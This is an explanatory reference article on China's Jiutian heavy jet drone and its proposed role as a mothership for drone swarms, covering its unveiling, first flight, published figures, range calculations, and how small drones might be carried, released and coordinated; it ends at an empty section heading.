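# The Jiutian: China's Large Drone for Launching Drone Swarms

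## The Jiutian's origins, unveiling and first flight

The Jiutian is a large jet-powered drone from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the country's dominant, state-owned aircraft maker. Its maximum take-off weight is 16 tonnes, roughly three times that of an American MQ-9 Reaper, and AVIC advertises it for jobs ranging from carrying cargo to launching missiles. Most of the attention it gets is for its role as a carrier that would release small drones in flight. The drones would travel in the mission module, an exchangeable container in the fuselage, and AVIC has shown a version of the module for this purpose. *Large, unmanned jet makes maiden flight* (Zhao, 2025), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the number of small drones at over a hundred.

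A mothership is an aircraft that carries smaller drones and releases them in the air. Its main advantage is that it extends their range. Drones small and cheap enough to lose usually cannot fly very far, but a large aircraft can bring them within range of targets they could never reach from the ground. If the mothership is also unmanned, the operation puts no aircrew at risk.

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their actions. If one finds a target or is shot down, the others adjust. Drones that each fly their own programmed route are not a swarm in this sense, no matter how many there are, though press coverage of the Jiutian often uses the word for any large number of drones. A loitering munition, which newspapers often call a "kamikaze drone", is a small expendable drone that waits over an area and then strikes a target by flying into it. An operator can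 launch a single loitering munition, and a swarm need not include any, since all its drones may carry cameras or jammers instead.

As of early December 2026, the public evidence amounts to one flight by one aircraft. There is none of a drone leaving its bay.

### Unveiling and names

The Jiutian had come to foreign notice by 6 November 2024, when photographs of it at Zhuhai, in southern China, spread online in the week before the city's biennial airshow. Trevithick (2024) described the photographs in *New Heavyweight Chinese Jet Drone Looks To Be A Swarm Mothership*, for the defence news site TWZ, calling the aircraft a new drone "or a mockup thereof". He cited reports of a maximum take-off weight, including fuel and load, of around ten tons, and counted four empty weapon mountings under each wing. Markings on the centre section, in Chinese and garbled English, referred to a beehive, so he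 concluded that AVIC was at least depicting a carrier for drone swarms.

The ten-ton figure was superseded within a week, when the show opened on 12 November and AVIC presented a 16-tonne aircraft. Kadidal (2024) reported its specifications in *Airshow China 2024* for the defence publisher Janes. AVIC described the aircraft as a "large unmanned aerial common platform" for maritime strike and surveillance, long-range cargo transport, border defence, emergency rescue, and airborne communications relay. It showed several kinds of mission module, and the eight hardpoints, the mountings under the wings, now carried weapons. The small drones were one option among many, but TWZ's *China's High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown* (2025) reports that AVIC later confirmed through Chinese state media that the "beehive" wording referred to launching swarms, as Trevithick had thought.

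Jiutian, the name AVIC now uses for the aircraft, means "Nine Heavens", or more loosely "High Sky". In Chinese mythology it is the highest level of the heavens. The aircraft at the 2024 show also had "SS-UAV" painted on it (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle). Kadidal expands this as "Smart-configuration Support UAV", but TWZ said in 2024, and again thirteen months later, that the "SS" was unexplained.

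Kadidal's expansion is the one to use, because TWZ offers no alternative and his report draws on AVIC's own published material, though he does not quote AVIC for the expansion itself. The third name, "Jetank", is the most doubtful, because Defense-Aerospace's *China Pushes a Swarm-Carrying Mothership UAV Concept* (2025) traces it only to foreign press coverage of the same airframe.

### Designer, customer and builder

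AVIC's First Aircraft Design and Research Institute designed the Jiutian, and Shaanxi Unmanned Equipment Technology Company, a state-owned aviation enterprise, commissioned it. Zhao names both, as does Kadidal in *China's Jiutian drone swarm-launching UAV conducts first flight*, which relies on the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV). The two accounts are hardly independent, since both rest on announcements by Chinese state bodies, but the manufacturer's own account is about the best evidence there is of who designed an aircraft.

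The customer is a state-owned company, and the announcements don't name any branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as a buyer. The commission therefore doesn't show whether the air force asked for a drone mothership. The company could be acting for a military customer or planning to sell the aircraft abroad. On the day of the first flight, The Aviationist (2025), an aviation news site, suggested that export was more likely, because AVIC had displayed the Jiutian at a trade show and there was little information about PLA interest in it.

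It is less clear who built the aircraft. Defense Update says that AVIC designed it and that Xi'an Chida Aircraft Parts Manufacturing, which it places under Guangzhou Haige Communications, built it. Defense Update gives no source, and no confirmation from AVIC, Chida or Haige has turned up. Chida may have made only some of the structure, since its name suggests a parts supplier rather than the assembler of a 16-tonne jet, but that is a guess from the name alone. Without firmer evidence, it is safer to call AVIC the manufacturer, as TWZ does, and to treat Chida's role as unconfirmed.

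The Jiutian has also been wrongly attributed to the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state group separate from AVIC with its own drones, including the Caihong series. AVIC announced the Jiutian's first flight and claimed the design.

### The first flight

The Jiutian's first flight came later than planned. On 20 May 2025, CGTN, the international arm of Chinese state television, announced the flight for June in *China's Jiutian strike drone set for maiden flight in June* (2025). The Chinese diplomat Zhang Meifang repeated the date on X the next day. Defense Update also expected the flight by the end of June and said a programme of flight and mission tests would lead to "formal PLA induction", a claim that AVIC's announcements do not support.

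The first flight did not take place in June, or during the summer or autumn. No public explanation for the delay has turned up. A delay of five or six months is not unusual for a new aircraft of this size, so it is weak evidence of a specific problem.

According to Zhao, a prototype took off from an airport in Pucheng, a county in Shaanxi province, on the morning of 11 December 2025, made a short flight and landed at the same airfield. AVIC said engineers used the flight to test the drone's overall design and basic flight performance. Defense-Aerospace notes that AVIC published no detailed test report or timetable for further flights, and that the video did not show the bay in operation.

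CCTV broadcast images that day and fuller footage the next. Kadidal describes the aircraft taking off, flying over the airbase with its landing gear down, and landing. Leaving the gear down is common practice on a maiden flight because it avoids the risk of the wheels getting stuck in the retracted position, but it also adds drag, which keeps the aircraft slow. The footage is therefore consistent with a cautious flight around the airfield. It is good evidence that a full-size Jiutian exists and that its engine and controls work well enough for it to take off and land. It provides almost no evidence about the speed, height and endurance that AVIC advertises, or about how the aircraft would behave with six tonnes aboard.

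State media changed their emphasis between May and December. In May, CGTN introduced the Jiutian as a "strike drone" and CCTV broadcast a concept video of Jiutians attacking American warships. In December, the headline of the official news agency's report, Xinhua's *China's 'Jiutian' large drone takes first flight, aims for versatile civil roles* (2025), put civilian work first, and The Aviationist found the stress on disaster relief unusual. Coverage openly discussed the weapons, however. Zhao listed guided bombs, cruise missiles and loitering munitions among the possible loads, and Gong's *China's 16-tonne 'drone mothership' makes first flight* (2025), written for CGTN two days after the flight, mentioned attack and reconnaissance a few lines after forest firefighting.

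The footage also helps address Trevithick's earlier doubt about whether the Zhuhai exhibit was a real aircraft. Kadidal noticed that the aircraft at the 2024 show and the one that flew both had the serial number 004 on the rear fuselage, and he takes them to be the same aircraft. If he is right, the exhibit was not a mock-up, or at least AVIC could make it fly within thirteen months.

It had been reasonable to doubt that the Jiutian shown at Zhuhai was a real aircraft. Exhibitors there often show models, and Trevithick judged that the CH-6, another large jet drone displayed there in 2021, was more likely a mock-up than an aircraft. On the day the Jiutian flew, The Aviationist was still suggesting that the one at Zhuhai might have been a mock-up. The matching number makes that less likely but does not rule it out, since AVIC could have painted 004 on a display model and then on the aircraft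 it represented. Defense-Aerospace attributes the same match to unnamed defence officials, but it lists Kadidal's article among its references, so this may not be a second observation.

AVIC may instead have exhibited a genuine but unfinished airframe at Zhuhai and spent the next year completing it, which would fit the late first flight fairly well. Public information doesn't establish which explanation is correct. The question matters less now than in 2024, because by December 2025 AVIC had a Jiutian that could fly, whatever it had shown at Zhuhai. The number also doesn't establish that aircraft 001 to 003 exist.

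### Status in December 2026

A year on, no public report has turned up of a second flight, a release of drones from the bay, a delivery, any order beyond the original commission, or service with the PLA. *China pairs undersea drone mothership with multidomain war vision* (Honrada, 2026), a survey of China's drone carriers published in Asia Times in September 2026, mentions nothing more recent for the Jiutian than the test flight of the previous December.

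The prototype has probably flown more than once. Manufacturers announce maiden flights but seldom later ones, and TWZ described the aircraft in December 2025 as being in flight testing. The lack of news about drone releases is slightly better evidence that none has happened, since a successful release would make good footage and state media had already broadcast an animated one. But AVIC might have reasons to keep a military test secret.

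The lack of news about buyers is also weak evidence that there are none. The public summary of Janes' *Special Report* (2026), a review of Chinese drone programmes from the end of June, covers three new types that AVIC unveiled and flew that year, but has no news of the Jiutian. One of the three, a cargo drone named the HH-200, first flew in April 2026, also at Pucheng, and by June an engineer at AVIC's Xi'an subsidiary was already talking of 21 orders. So AVIC's staff do publicise sales, at least of a civilian cargo drone. The same may not be true of military purchases, although the PLA discloses some of those too. TWZ reports that in November 2025 the PLA announced that the GJ-11, a flying-wing combat drone, had entered service. The PLA has probably not put the Jiutian into regular service, but whether it has ordered any or is paying for the tests is unknown.

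No public report has turned up that places the Jiutian at the next Zhuhai airshow, which opened on 7 December 2026, although that was the obvious place for it to reappear. Wu, Fu and Yang (2026), in *第十六届中国航展明日开幕 多款国产先进无人机集中亮相*, a round-up of the show's drones for China National Radio on the eve of the opening, described about a dozen types, including AVIC's Wing Loong 3 and a twin-engined cargo drone that can lift two tonnes, but did not mention the Jiutian.

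It is also missing from China Youth Daily's *无人装备成为中国航展“明星展品”* (2026), a front-page report on the unmanned exhibits. This omission is more surprising than the first, because the report includes a passage on operating a hundred or more unmanned vehicles at once, with the example of a system that lets a dozen or so soldiers direct them from consoles in a vehicle. Neither report covers every exhibit, so AVIC may have had a Jiutian, or a model of one, somewhere on the site. If it did, Chinese reporters looking for striking drones left out the largest one that AVIC had shown there two years before.

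## The airframe and its published figures

The Jiutian looks more like a transport or ground-attack aircraft than a fighter. TWZ compared its outline to a mix of the A-10 and the OV-10, two American attack aircraft built for fairly slow flight. The wing sits high on the fuselage and has almost no sweep. A long, straight wing gives a lot of lift for little drag at moderate speeds, which helps an aircraft carry a heavy load to high altitude, but its drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Small winglets reduce the drag from air spilling around the wingtips.

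The single engine sits in a pod on top of the rear fuselage. The tail behind it is H-shaped, with an upright fin at each end of a horizontal surface, so the exhaust can pass between the fins. Mounting the engine on top leaves the belly free for the mission module and makes the intake less likely to suck in stones from the runway. The main wheels fold into pods under the wings, which also keeps the fuselage clear. AVIC hasn't explained these choices, but those are the usual reasons for them. TWZ thought the landing gear looked tough enough for rough airfields. That would fit AVIC's claim of short take-offs and landings, although it hasn't published a runway length.

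Kadidal and CCTV call the engine a turbofan without naming the model. Only Sun (2025), in *“九天”的“杀手锏”藏不住了*, identifies it as a modified Qinling, the Chinese version of the 1960s British Rolls-Royce Spey. The engine's name is best treated as unconfirmed. Sun writes from a PLA unit and might know it, but he also says the Jiutian has a "joined wing", with front and rear wings linked by vertical structures, and the aircraft in the photographs has no such wing.

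A turret under the nose holds cameras, probably for both visible light and infrared, and TWZ says it could also contain a laser for guiding weapons. The Aviationist found the turret both in the artwork and on the aircraft that flew. A dome on top of the nose probably covers a satellite antenna, which would let operators control the aircraft from beyond the horizon. The nose cone is a radome, a cover that radio waves can pass through. In *可在多种环境执行任务,堪称“六边形战士”,国产“九天”无人机首飞成功* (Fan, 2025), the Chinese military commentator Fu Qianshao says the aircraft at Zhuhai carried a synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed images of the ground as the aircraft moves. TWZ infers only that there is room for a radar.

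### Weapons on display

Fan, who visited the 2024 show for the Global Times, saw air-to-air, anti-ship and air-to-ground missiles and glide bombs on the eight hardpoints. Other observers have put names to them, with varying certainty:

- **PL-12, a medium-range air-to-air missile (firm).** TWZ and Fu both name it. The exact version is open: an expert interviewed for CCTV News' *最大载荷可达6吨 即将首飞的国产“九天”无人机有哪些亮点?* (2025) called it the PL-12E, while The Aviationist identified a PL-12AE in a CCTV video.
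- **TL-17, the export version of the KD-88 cruise missile (fairly firm).** TWZ and Army Recognition's *Chinese SS-UAV debuts as 6-ton "drone mothership"* agree on the missile. TWZ describes it as a land-attack weapon and Army Recognition as an anti-ship one.
- **LS-6, a 500 kg glide bomb (probable).** Fan confirms that there were glide bombs, but only Army Recognition gives the model and weight.
- **PL-15, a longer-range air-to-air missile (weak).** The Aviationist recognised it in the CCTV video, and no one reports seeing it under the wing at Zhuhai.

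CCTV News also lists guided bombs of the 1,000 kg class among the loads the aircraft could carry. There is no public evidence that a Jiutian has flown with or released any of these weapons.

The aircraft could not carry full loads on all eight hardpoints and in the module at once. The expert on CCTV News said four of the hardpoints could hold one tonne each, and AVIC's material, as Kadidal reported it in 2024, suggests a four-tonne limit for the module. Those loads alone total eight tonnes, two more than the maximum payload.

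### AVIC's figures and the conflicting reports

| Quantity | AVIC's figure | Conflicting report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16.35 m | – |
| Wingspan | 25 m | – |
| Height | 4.99 m | – |
| Maximum take-off weight | 16 t | about 10 t |
| Maximum payload | 6 t | – |
| Maximum mission altitude | 15,000 m | – |
| Speed | 108 to 378 knots (200 to 700 km/h) | top speed of 385 knots |
| Endurance | 12 h | – |
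| Ferry range | 7,000 km | about 13,000 km |

AVIC's figure is the better one in all three conflicts. The ten-tonne weight dates from before the airshow. *Static display of 'Jetank' UAV in Zhuhai ahead of 15th Airshow China* (Cui, 2024) gave 16 tonnes on 10 November, but *A new Chinese drone mothership* (FW MAG, 2024) still gave "roughly 10-ton" four days later. The lower weight is also hard to reconcile with the payload, since six tonnes of load would leave only four for the structure, engine and fuel.

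An Air Data News article gives the Jiutian a range of 13,000 km and an endurance of 12 hours, but these figures are incompatible. The aircraft would have to average 1,083 km/h to fly that far in 12 hours, which is slightly faster than sound at its cruising heights. At its stated top speed of 700 km/h, it would cover 8,400 km. The range figure may be a garbled version of the payload, which is about 13,200 pounds, though that is a guess.

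Kadidal attributed a speed of 378 knots to AVIC in 2024, then 385 knots, with a cruising speed of 377 knots, after the first flight. The 378-knot figure is preferable because it comes from the specifications AVIC published at the show and matches the 700 km/h in Chinese reports. The gap between 378 and 385 knots is under 2 per cent and makes no practical difference.

AVIC's performance figures are probably all design values rather than measurements. CCTV News gave the same speed, altitude, range and endurance in May 2025, when the structure of aircraft 04 was finished but engineers were still installing its systems. In April 2026 the project's head, Cao Jiang, gave the People's Daily the same weight, payload, endurance and range (*“九天苍穹”腾空记*, 2026). He did not say whether the prototype had reached them, though the article reports that the team began another round of tests the day after the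 first flight.

### Why the Jiutian can't carry six tonnes for 7,000 km

AVIC's 7,000 km figure is a ferry range, the distance the aircraft can fly one way, normally without a combat load. Army Recognition describes the aircraft as designed to carry "up to 6,000 kg of weapons over 7,000 km", which AVIC doesn't claim. The maximum take-off weight of 16 tonnes includes structure, fuel and payload, so at that weight each extra tonne of payload means carrying a tonne less fuel.

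The Breguet range equation gives an idea of how much distance this costs:

R = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W1/W2)

R is the range, V is the cruising speed, and L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio. c is the engine's fuel consumption, measured as the weight of fuel it burns per hour for each unit of thrust. W1 is the aircraft's weight at the start of the cruise, W2 is its weight at the end, and ln is the natural logarithm.

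The equation follows from level flight, where lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the engine has to supply a thrust of W divided by L/D. A heavier aircraft therefore burns more fuel per hour. As the aircraft burns fuel, it gets lighter and needs less thrust, and adding up the distance over the whole flight produces the logarithm.

AVIC has not published most of the inputs. The following values are assumptions:

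- V = 583 km/h, which is the ferry range divided by the endurance.
- L/D = 16, a reasonable value for a long-winged jet with nothing hanging under the wings.
- c = 0.6 per hour, typical of a fairly efficient turbofan.
- Empty weight = 7.2 t, or 45 per cent of the maximum, close to the proportion for the American Global Hawk, a large jet reconnaissance drone.

With these values, (V/c) × (L/D) is about 15,500 km. For the ferry flight, W2 is the empty weight of 7.2 tonnes. To cover 7,000 km, W1 must be 1.57 times W2, or 11.3 tonnes, so the aircraft needs about 4.1 tonnes of fuel.

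With six tonnes of payload, the structure and load weigh 13.2 tonnes, leaving 2.8 tonnes for fuel. The logarithm of 16/13.2 is 0.192, so the range falls to about 3,000 km one way. A four-tonne load, the apparent limit for the module, would leave room for all 4.1 tonnes of ferry fuel, and the aircraft could carry it about 4,800 km.

The empty weight matters a great deal to the result:

| Assumed empty weight | Fuel for a 7,000 km ferry flight | Fuel left with 6 t payload | One-way range with 6 t payload |
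|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 t | 3.4 t | 4.0 t | 4,500 km |
| 7.2 t | 4.1 t | 2.8 t | 3,000 km |
| 8.0 t | 4.5 t | 2.0 t | 2,100 km |
| 9.0 t | 5.1 t | 1.0 t | 1,000 km |

Each extra tonne of structure shortens a fully loaded Jiutian's range by roughly 1,100 to 1,200 km. To carry six tonnes for 7,000 km, it would have to weigh about 4.2 tonnes empty, or about a quarter of its maximum weight, which is not credible for an aircraft meant to lift such loads. If Sun is right about the Qinling, the engine's fuel consumption could well be higher than 0.6. At 0.75, the range with full payload drops from 3,000 to about 2,400 km.

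These are one-way distances. An aircraft that flew out with six tonnes and brought them home would have a combat radius of about 1,500 km under the original assumptions. If it released the whole load at the far end, it would return lighter and could go about 1,900 km out. Real figures would be lower, because the calculation leaves out climb, reserve fuel, time over the target and the drag of weapons under the wings. In China National Radio's *成功首飞!“巨无霸”无人机“九天”有哪些硬核本领?* (2025), Fu describes the radius as "several thousand kilometres", which is therefore plausible only for light loads.

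### Size compared with other drones

The Jiutian is much heavier than the best-known armed drones but not much wider. TWZ puts newer extended-range versions of the MQ-9 Reaper at about 5.3 tonnes and AVIC's own Wing Loong 3, a propeller-driven armed drone, at around six. The Jiutian's wingspan is 25 metres, compared with 20 for the standard Reaper and about 24 for the Wing Loong 3.

The Jiutian has about the same wingspan as the Wing Loong 3 but weighs more than two and a half times as much. Each metre of its wing has to support far more weight, so it must fly faster and use more thrust. It has more payload and speed but less endurance than a Reaper, which can stay in the air for more than a day.

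The Global Hawk is closer in weight, at 14.6 tonnes. Fu told Fan that the Jiutian is heavier and carries far more, but has less endurance. FlightGlobal compared the Jiutian's weight to that of the F-16, a light crewed fighter with a wingspan of less than ten metres. The two aircraft are similar in weight and, roughly, in weapons load, but not in performance, because the F-16 is supersonic and can manoeuvre hard.

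### Cargo, relay, survey and rescue

The Jiutian's chief designer, Li Ming, compared the drone to a smartphone and its mission modules to apps in the People's Daily. CCTV News reported that crews could switch it between mission types within two hours. The modules at the 2024 show included one for logistics and one for surveying cultural relics.

Cargo is the most developed of the civilian roles. AVIC proposes deliveries to mountains and islands, where a short take-off would be useful. Sun writes of six-tonne deliveries, but cargo carried inside the module would be limited to about four tonnes. The aircraft could also supply troops, for example at the Chinese bases TWZ mentions in the Himalayas and on islands in the South China Sea. Altair's *Jiutian* (2026), from the Polish aviation press, describes a dispersed transport concept that would reduce dependence on vulnerable ground supply lines.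 TWZ still expects cargo to be a secondary job at most, because Chinese companies are already developing dedicated cargo drones. That seems right, since the Jiutian has eight hardpoints that a cargo drone doesn't need.

The aircraft is better suited to relaying communications. From 15,000 metres the horizon is about 440 km away, so one Jiutian could connect radios across a large area after an earthquake had destroyed the masts, or link military units in the same way. China National Radio reports that the aircraft can supply 90 kilowatts of electricity to its payload, which would be ample for relay equipment and would also help power a strong radar or jammer.

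Cai (2024), in *“无人航空母机”“九天”重型无人机亮相中国航展*, reported that the aircraft could drop four tonnes of dry powder on a forest fire at once, which matches the module's limit. Her China News Service report also carried a claim that the relic-survey module could find objects five metres underground. She named no instrument or test, and this ability is the least convincing of those advertised. AVIC also proposes using the aircraft for mapping, mineral surveys and disaster damage assessment, all of which a much smaller drone could do.

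State media shifted their emphasis further towards civilian uses in 2026. In 2024, Cai wrote that the Jiutian would meet military needs first and also serve the civilian market. The People's Daily article of April 2026 lists transport, rescue, firefighting, sowing and weather modification, and does not mention weapons or swarms.

It also reports that the city of Xi'an identified a gap in the market for heavy, configurable drones in 2023, set up the company that commissioned the Jiutian, and invested 234 million yuan (a little over $30 million) through a municipal investment firm. Xi'an Chida assembled the structure, and its production director, Huang Zhen, discussed the work in the article. Cai had already named Xi'an Chida as the manufacturer in 2024, so its part in the project is well supported. The long list of civilian roles is weak evidence that customers have asked for them, because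 a city that wants aerospace jobs and sales has good reason to advertise as many uses as possible.

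## Carrying, releasing and controlling the smaller drones

The module that would make the Jiutian a mothership is labeled "Isomerism Hive Module" in English. Its Chinese name, 异构蜂巢任务舱, begins with *yigou*, which in chemistry means isomerism, the existence of compounds with the same atoms in different arrangements. In computing and engineering, *yigou* means "heterogeneous". Sun explains it as different kinds mixed together, with some of the drones scouting while others jam. "Heterogeneous hive module" is therefore the better translation, and whoever wrote the label probably chose the chemistry meaning by mistake.

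The Aviationist read the label as "Immersion Hive Module", a mistranslation, and suggested that it might refer to autonomous software, possibly AI-enabled, like Hivemind from the American company Shield AI. The Chinese term describes a mixed load, so it doesn't support that idea.

### How many drones would fit

The module is usually said to hold over a hundred drones. Sun's phrase, 上百架, loosely means a hundred or more, and he applies it to "micro" drones or loitering munitions. AVIC has apparently not published a loading plan, and no public report found so far names a drone type for the module.

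The claim can still be checked against the container's capacity. The container's apparent limit is four tonnes, and Kadidal gives its dimensions as 6 by 1.5 by 1.1 metres, or 9.9 cubic metres. Each of a hundred drones would get at most 40 kg and 0.099 cubic metres, including its share of the racks and release gear. If the dimensions are external, and walls and doors take 5 cm off each face, the space per drone falls to about 0.083 cubic metres.

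That is tight but feasible. Drones lying across the module could sit in four rows of 25, each in a slot 1.5 metres long, 27 cm high and 24 cm wide, which could hold a folded loitering munition. The American Switchblade 600 weighs about 30 kg with its launch tube and flies for around 40 minutes. The module could therefore plausibly carry a hundred small munitions, but not a hundred long-range attack drones.

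Zhang and Dong (2025), in *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare*, recommend much bigger fixed-wing drones, with folding wings and a take-off weight above 150 kg. They looked at what a low-cost Chinese swarm would need in a war against a strong opponent, starting from the requirement that it fight at long distance. By weight, the Jiutian's module could carry at most 26 of these drones.

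Their comparison of nine existing drones shows what the extra weight provides. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures and the four-tonne limit, without allowing for the weight of racks.

| Drone | Weight | Payload | Range | Most in 4 t | Combined payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAR (Germany) | 120 kg | 30 kg | 500 km | 33 | 990 kg |
| Harpy (Israel) | 135 kg | 32 kg | 500 km | 29 | 928 kg |
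| Harop (Israel) | 160 kg | 70 kg | 1,000 km | 25 | 1,750 kg |
| Shahed-136 (Iran) | 200 kg | 36 kg | over 1,000 km | 20 | 720 kg |

Payload makes up between 18 and 44 per cent of the weight of these four. If a 40 kg drone used a quarter of its weight for payload, it would carry about 10 kg, and a hundred of them would deliver roughly as much in total as the 33 DARs. Smaller drones have less range, however, and each hit does less damage. Every drone needs an autopilot, a radio and usually a camera, which take up a larger share of a small drone's weight and leave less to divide between fuel and warhead. Ten kilograms of explosive can wreck a radar or a parked aircraft, but would be unlikely to sink a large warship.

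The module may run out of space before it reaches its weight limit. Zhang and Dong give dimensions for eight of the nine drones, and none of the eight would fit in the module at any angle with its wings spread. Each has a length and a wingspan of at least two metres, while the module's cross-section is only 1.86 metres from corner to corner. A drone the size of a Harpy might fit in a slot 36 cm square if its wings folded flat against its body. The module could then hold two rows of twelve, or 24 drones, which is close to the limit by weight. A Shahed-136 is 3.5 metres long, so the module would have room for only one row.

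The 150 kg threshold does not fully apply to the Jiutian. Zhang and Dong want heavy drones because the swarm has to cover a long distance, but a mothership can cover much of that distance for it. Carrying 150 kg drones instead of 40 kg ones would let the Jiutian stay hundreds of kilometres further from the target, but it could release only about a quarter as many. A mixed load would fall in between, for example ten drones of 160 kg and sixty of 40 kg, which together weigh four tonnes.

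### Getting the drones out of the module

The concept video that CCTV broadcast in May 2025 shows top-hinged doors along the sides of the fuselage. The Aviationist matched them to panel lines in a photograph of the real aircraft on a runway, and Defense Update also describes bays that open sideways on both sides. The existence of side doors is therefore fairly well supported, but the release mechanism behind them is unknown. It could be a set of tubes, or a rack that pushes out one drone at a time. The mechanism would have to eject each drone clear of the wheel pods and the tail. It would also have to empty the module evenly, because a four-tonne load is a quarter of the aircraft's maximum weight and an uneven release would upset its balance.

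Speed is a harder problem. AVIC gives the Jiutian's minimum speed as 108 knots (200 km/h) but does not say at what altitude or weight. It is probably a sea-level figure, since that is where an aircraft can fly slowest. In level flight, lift equals weight:

W = ½ρV²SC

W is the aircraft's weight, ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed, S is the wing area and C is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and angle. At minimum speed C is as high as the wing can manage, so the only way to make up for thinner air is to fly faster. The minimum speed therefore rises with the square root of the fall in density. In a standard atmosphere, it works out as follows:

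| Altitude | Air density compared with sea level | Minimum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 100% | 108 kt (200 km/h) |
| 4,000 m | 67% | 132 kt (245 km/h) |
| 10,000 m | 34% | 186 kt (344 km/h) |
| 15,000 m | 16% | 271 kt (502 km/h) |

These may be underestimates for a loaded aircraft, because minimum speed also rises with the square root of weight. If AVIC's figure is for a ten-tonne Jiutian, one at the full 16 tonnes would have to fly at about 340 knots or more at 15,000 metres, not far below its top speed.

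The Jiutian could not simply release quadcopters at that height. Most small quadcopters fly at less than 100 km/h, so a 500 km/h airflow would tumble them. Even after slowing down, they would have to spin their rotors about two and a half times as fast as at sea level to stay up, and the cold, around −56°C, would drain their batteries. Yet the CCTV video depicts quadcopter-like drones leaving the Jiutian alongside winged ones. Defense Update considers small multirotors unlikely and smaller swarms of winged one-way attack drones realistic, and these figures support that view.

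The Jiutian could get around the problem by descending. At 4,000 metres, its minimum speed of 245 km/h is still too fast for a quadcopter but falls within the range of top speeds that Zhang and Dong list for winged drones, 180 to 400 km/h. Those drones have ceilings of 3,000 to 4,600 metres, so they could not hold their height much further up anyway. Descending takes fuel and time, and it gives up the high altitude that is one of the Jiutian's main selling points.

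Alternatively, the Jiutian could stay high and drop the drones in canisters or under small parachutes. The drones would slow down, fall into thicker air and start their motors. Falling from 15,000 to 3,000 metres at an average of 30 metres per second would take nearly seven minutes, during which a steady 100 km/h wind would carry them about 11 km off course. This is probably the only practical way to deliver quadcopters from high altitude, but the parachutes and canisters would use up some of the module's limited space and weight allowance.

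Winged drones could use the height to extend their range. A drone that unfolded its wings after release and glided ten metres forward for every metre of descent, a plausible ratio for a simple design, would cover 120 km on the way down to 3,000 metres without using fuel. But the wings have to open reliably in a fast airflow, and the engine has to start. Zhang and Dong recommend box launchers, for which they say the key technologies include motor-driven wing unfolding and a clutch to connect the propeller to the piston engine once the drone is outside the box. An electric propeller would not need the clutch, but it would limit the drone to the energy its battery can hold.

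### Evidence from other air launches

Aircraft in flight can release around a hundred drones if the drones are small enough. In October 2016, three American F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake in California. Each Perdix weighed about 290 grams, had a wingspan of 30 cm and could fly for about 20 minutes. The whole swarm weighed about 30 kg, less than the Jiutian's module could carry per drone if it held a hundred. The Pentagon, which announced the test the following January, said the drones had made decisions collectively and flown in formation. The test is good evidence that many drones can leave fast aircraft and find one another. But the Perdix drones carried no warheads, and very light drones slow down quickly and survive rough handling better than heavy ones.

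There is less public information about China's work. In *Chinese company Zhongtian Feilong unveils UAV 'mothership'*, Murray and Dominguez describe a much smaller drone that takes off vertically and has a dispenser under its belly. Zhongtian Feilong's video appears to show it releasing four drones in flight. The company said the drone could launch a loitering munition, a jamming drone and a reconnaissance drone together, a smaller version of the Jiutian's mixed load.

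In a 2026 cargo test, the LUCA, a seven-tonne drone from the state-owned arms maker Norinco, flew a programmed route, opened its cargo door and dropped its load automatically, according to China Military's *China's 7-ton-class logistics drone completes airdrop test, advancing intelligent delivery capabilities* (2026). It can release cargo precisely from 300 metres. Chinese engineers can evidently automate the doors and the drop, but a drone, unlike a crate, has to start flying after its release.

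### Linking up after release

The drones would leave the aircraft strung out in a line. AVIC has not published a release rate, but at two drones a second, releasing a hundred would take 50 seconds. In that time, the Jiutian would cover about 3.4 km at 245 km/h, or about 7 km at 500 km/h. The first drones out would have to circle or slow down while the others caught up, unless the drones attacked one after another.

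They could then operate in three ways, or in some combination of them:

- **Remote control:** a person steers each drone, or at least gives it instructions, over a radio link.
- **Pre-programmed flight:** each drone follows a route and attacks coordinates that the crew loaded before take-off. It needs no link, but it can't respond to a target that moves.
- **Onboard coordination:** the drones exchange information and their own computers decide which of them does what.

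Only the last of these makes a group of drones a swarm in the strict sense. A person can still supervise the swarm, for example by choosing the targets and letting the drones divide the targets among themselves.

The control Sun describes for the Jiutian is mostly remote. He says operators would watch the reconnaissance pictures in real time and issue commands, with the Jiutian relaying the signals, an arrangement he calls "human in the loop". The relay is credible because the horizon is 440 km away from an altitude of 15,000 metres. If the Jiutian descended to release the drones, it would have to climb again to regain that reach. A command sent through a geostationary satellite would arrive about a quarter of a second late, and the returning video would be delayed by the same amount. An operator could still approve targets with the combined half-second delay, but would find it awkward to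 steer a drone into a moving target.

The number of drones is a bigger obstacle to remote control than delay. Flying a hundred drones individually would require a hundred operators, and one aircraft would have to relay a hundred video links. A swarm of that size would have to navigate and keep formation by itself, while the operators made only a few decisions. Sun does not say how the work would be divided.

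### Sharing out targets

Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, have described in detail how drones can coordinate using onboard computers. In *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave every drone two computers. A simple, fast one keeps the drone stable in the air, while a more powerful one recognises targets in camera images, plans the route and coordinates with the other drones to divide up tasks. The swarm has no central controller whose loss would stop it, and people on the ground can still see its status and send it commands.

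Such negotiation becomes difficult as the swarm grows. A swarm of 100 drones has 4,950 possible pairs, and if every drone had to track every other, the radio traffic could overload the network. Liu and colleagues' system therefore splits the swarm into smaller groups according to the mission and which drones can reach each other by radio. Ten groups of ten would have only 450 pairs within them.

Liu and colleagues tested the system with 21 fixed-wing drones, which flew in formation and recognised and tracked targets. They also flew fixed-wing and tilt-rotor aircraft in one swarm, so a mixed load like the one described on the Jiutian's label is not a new idea in China. Another team had earlier flown up to 50 drones, but Liu and colleagues say that experiment covered launching, flying and landing together, not shared missions. These were field experiments, however, and the university has no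 known connection with the Jiutian.

There is no public evidence that the Jiutian's own drones use AI. The CCTV video shows them coordinating an attack on American warships, but it is an animation and so isn't evidence of working software. Coordination doesn't depend on launching from the air, so AVIC could well buy or adapt a system that another Chinese organisation has already developed. The general state of Chinese swarm technology is therefore a better guide to how the drones might coordinate than anything published about the Jiutian.

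### How far Chinese swarms have come

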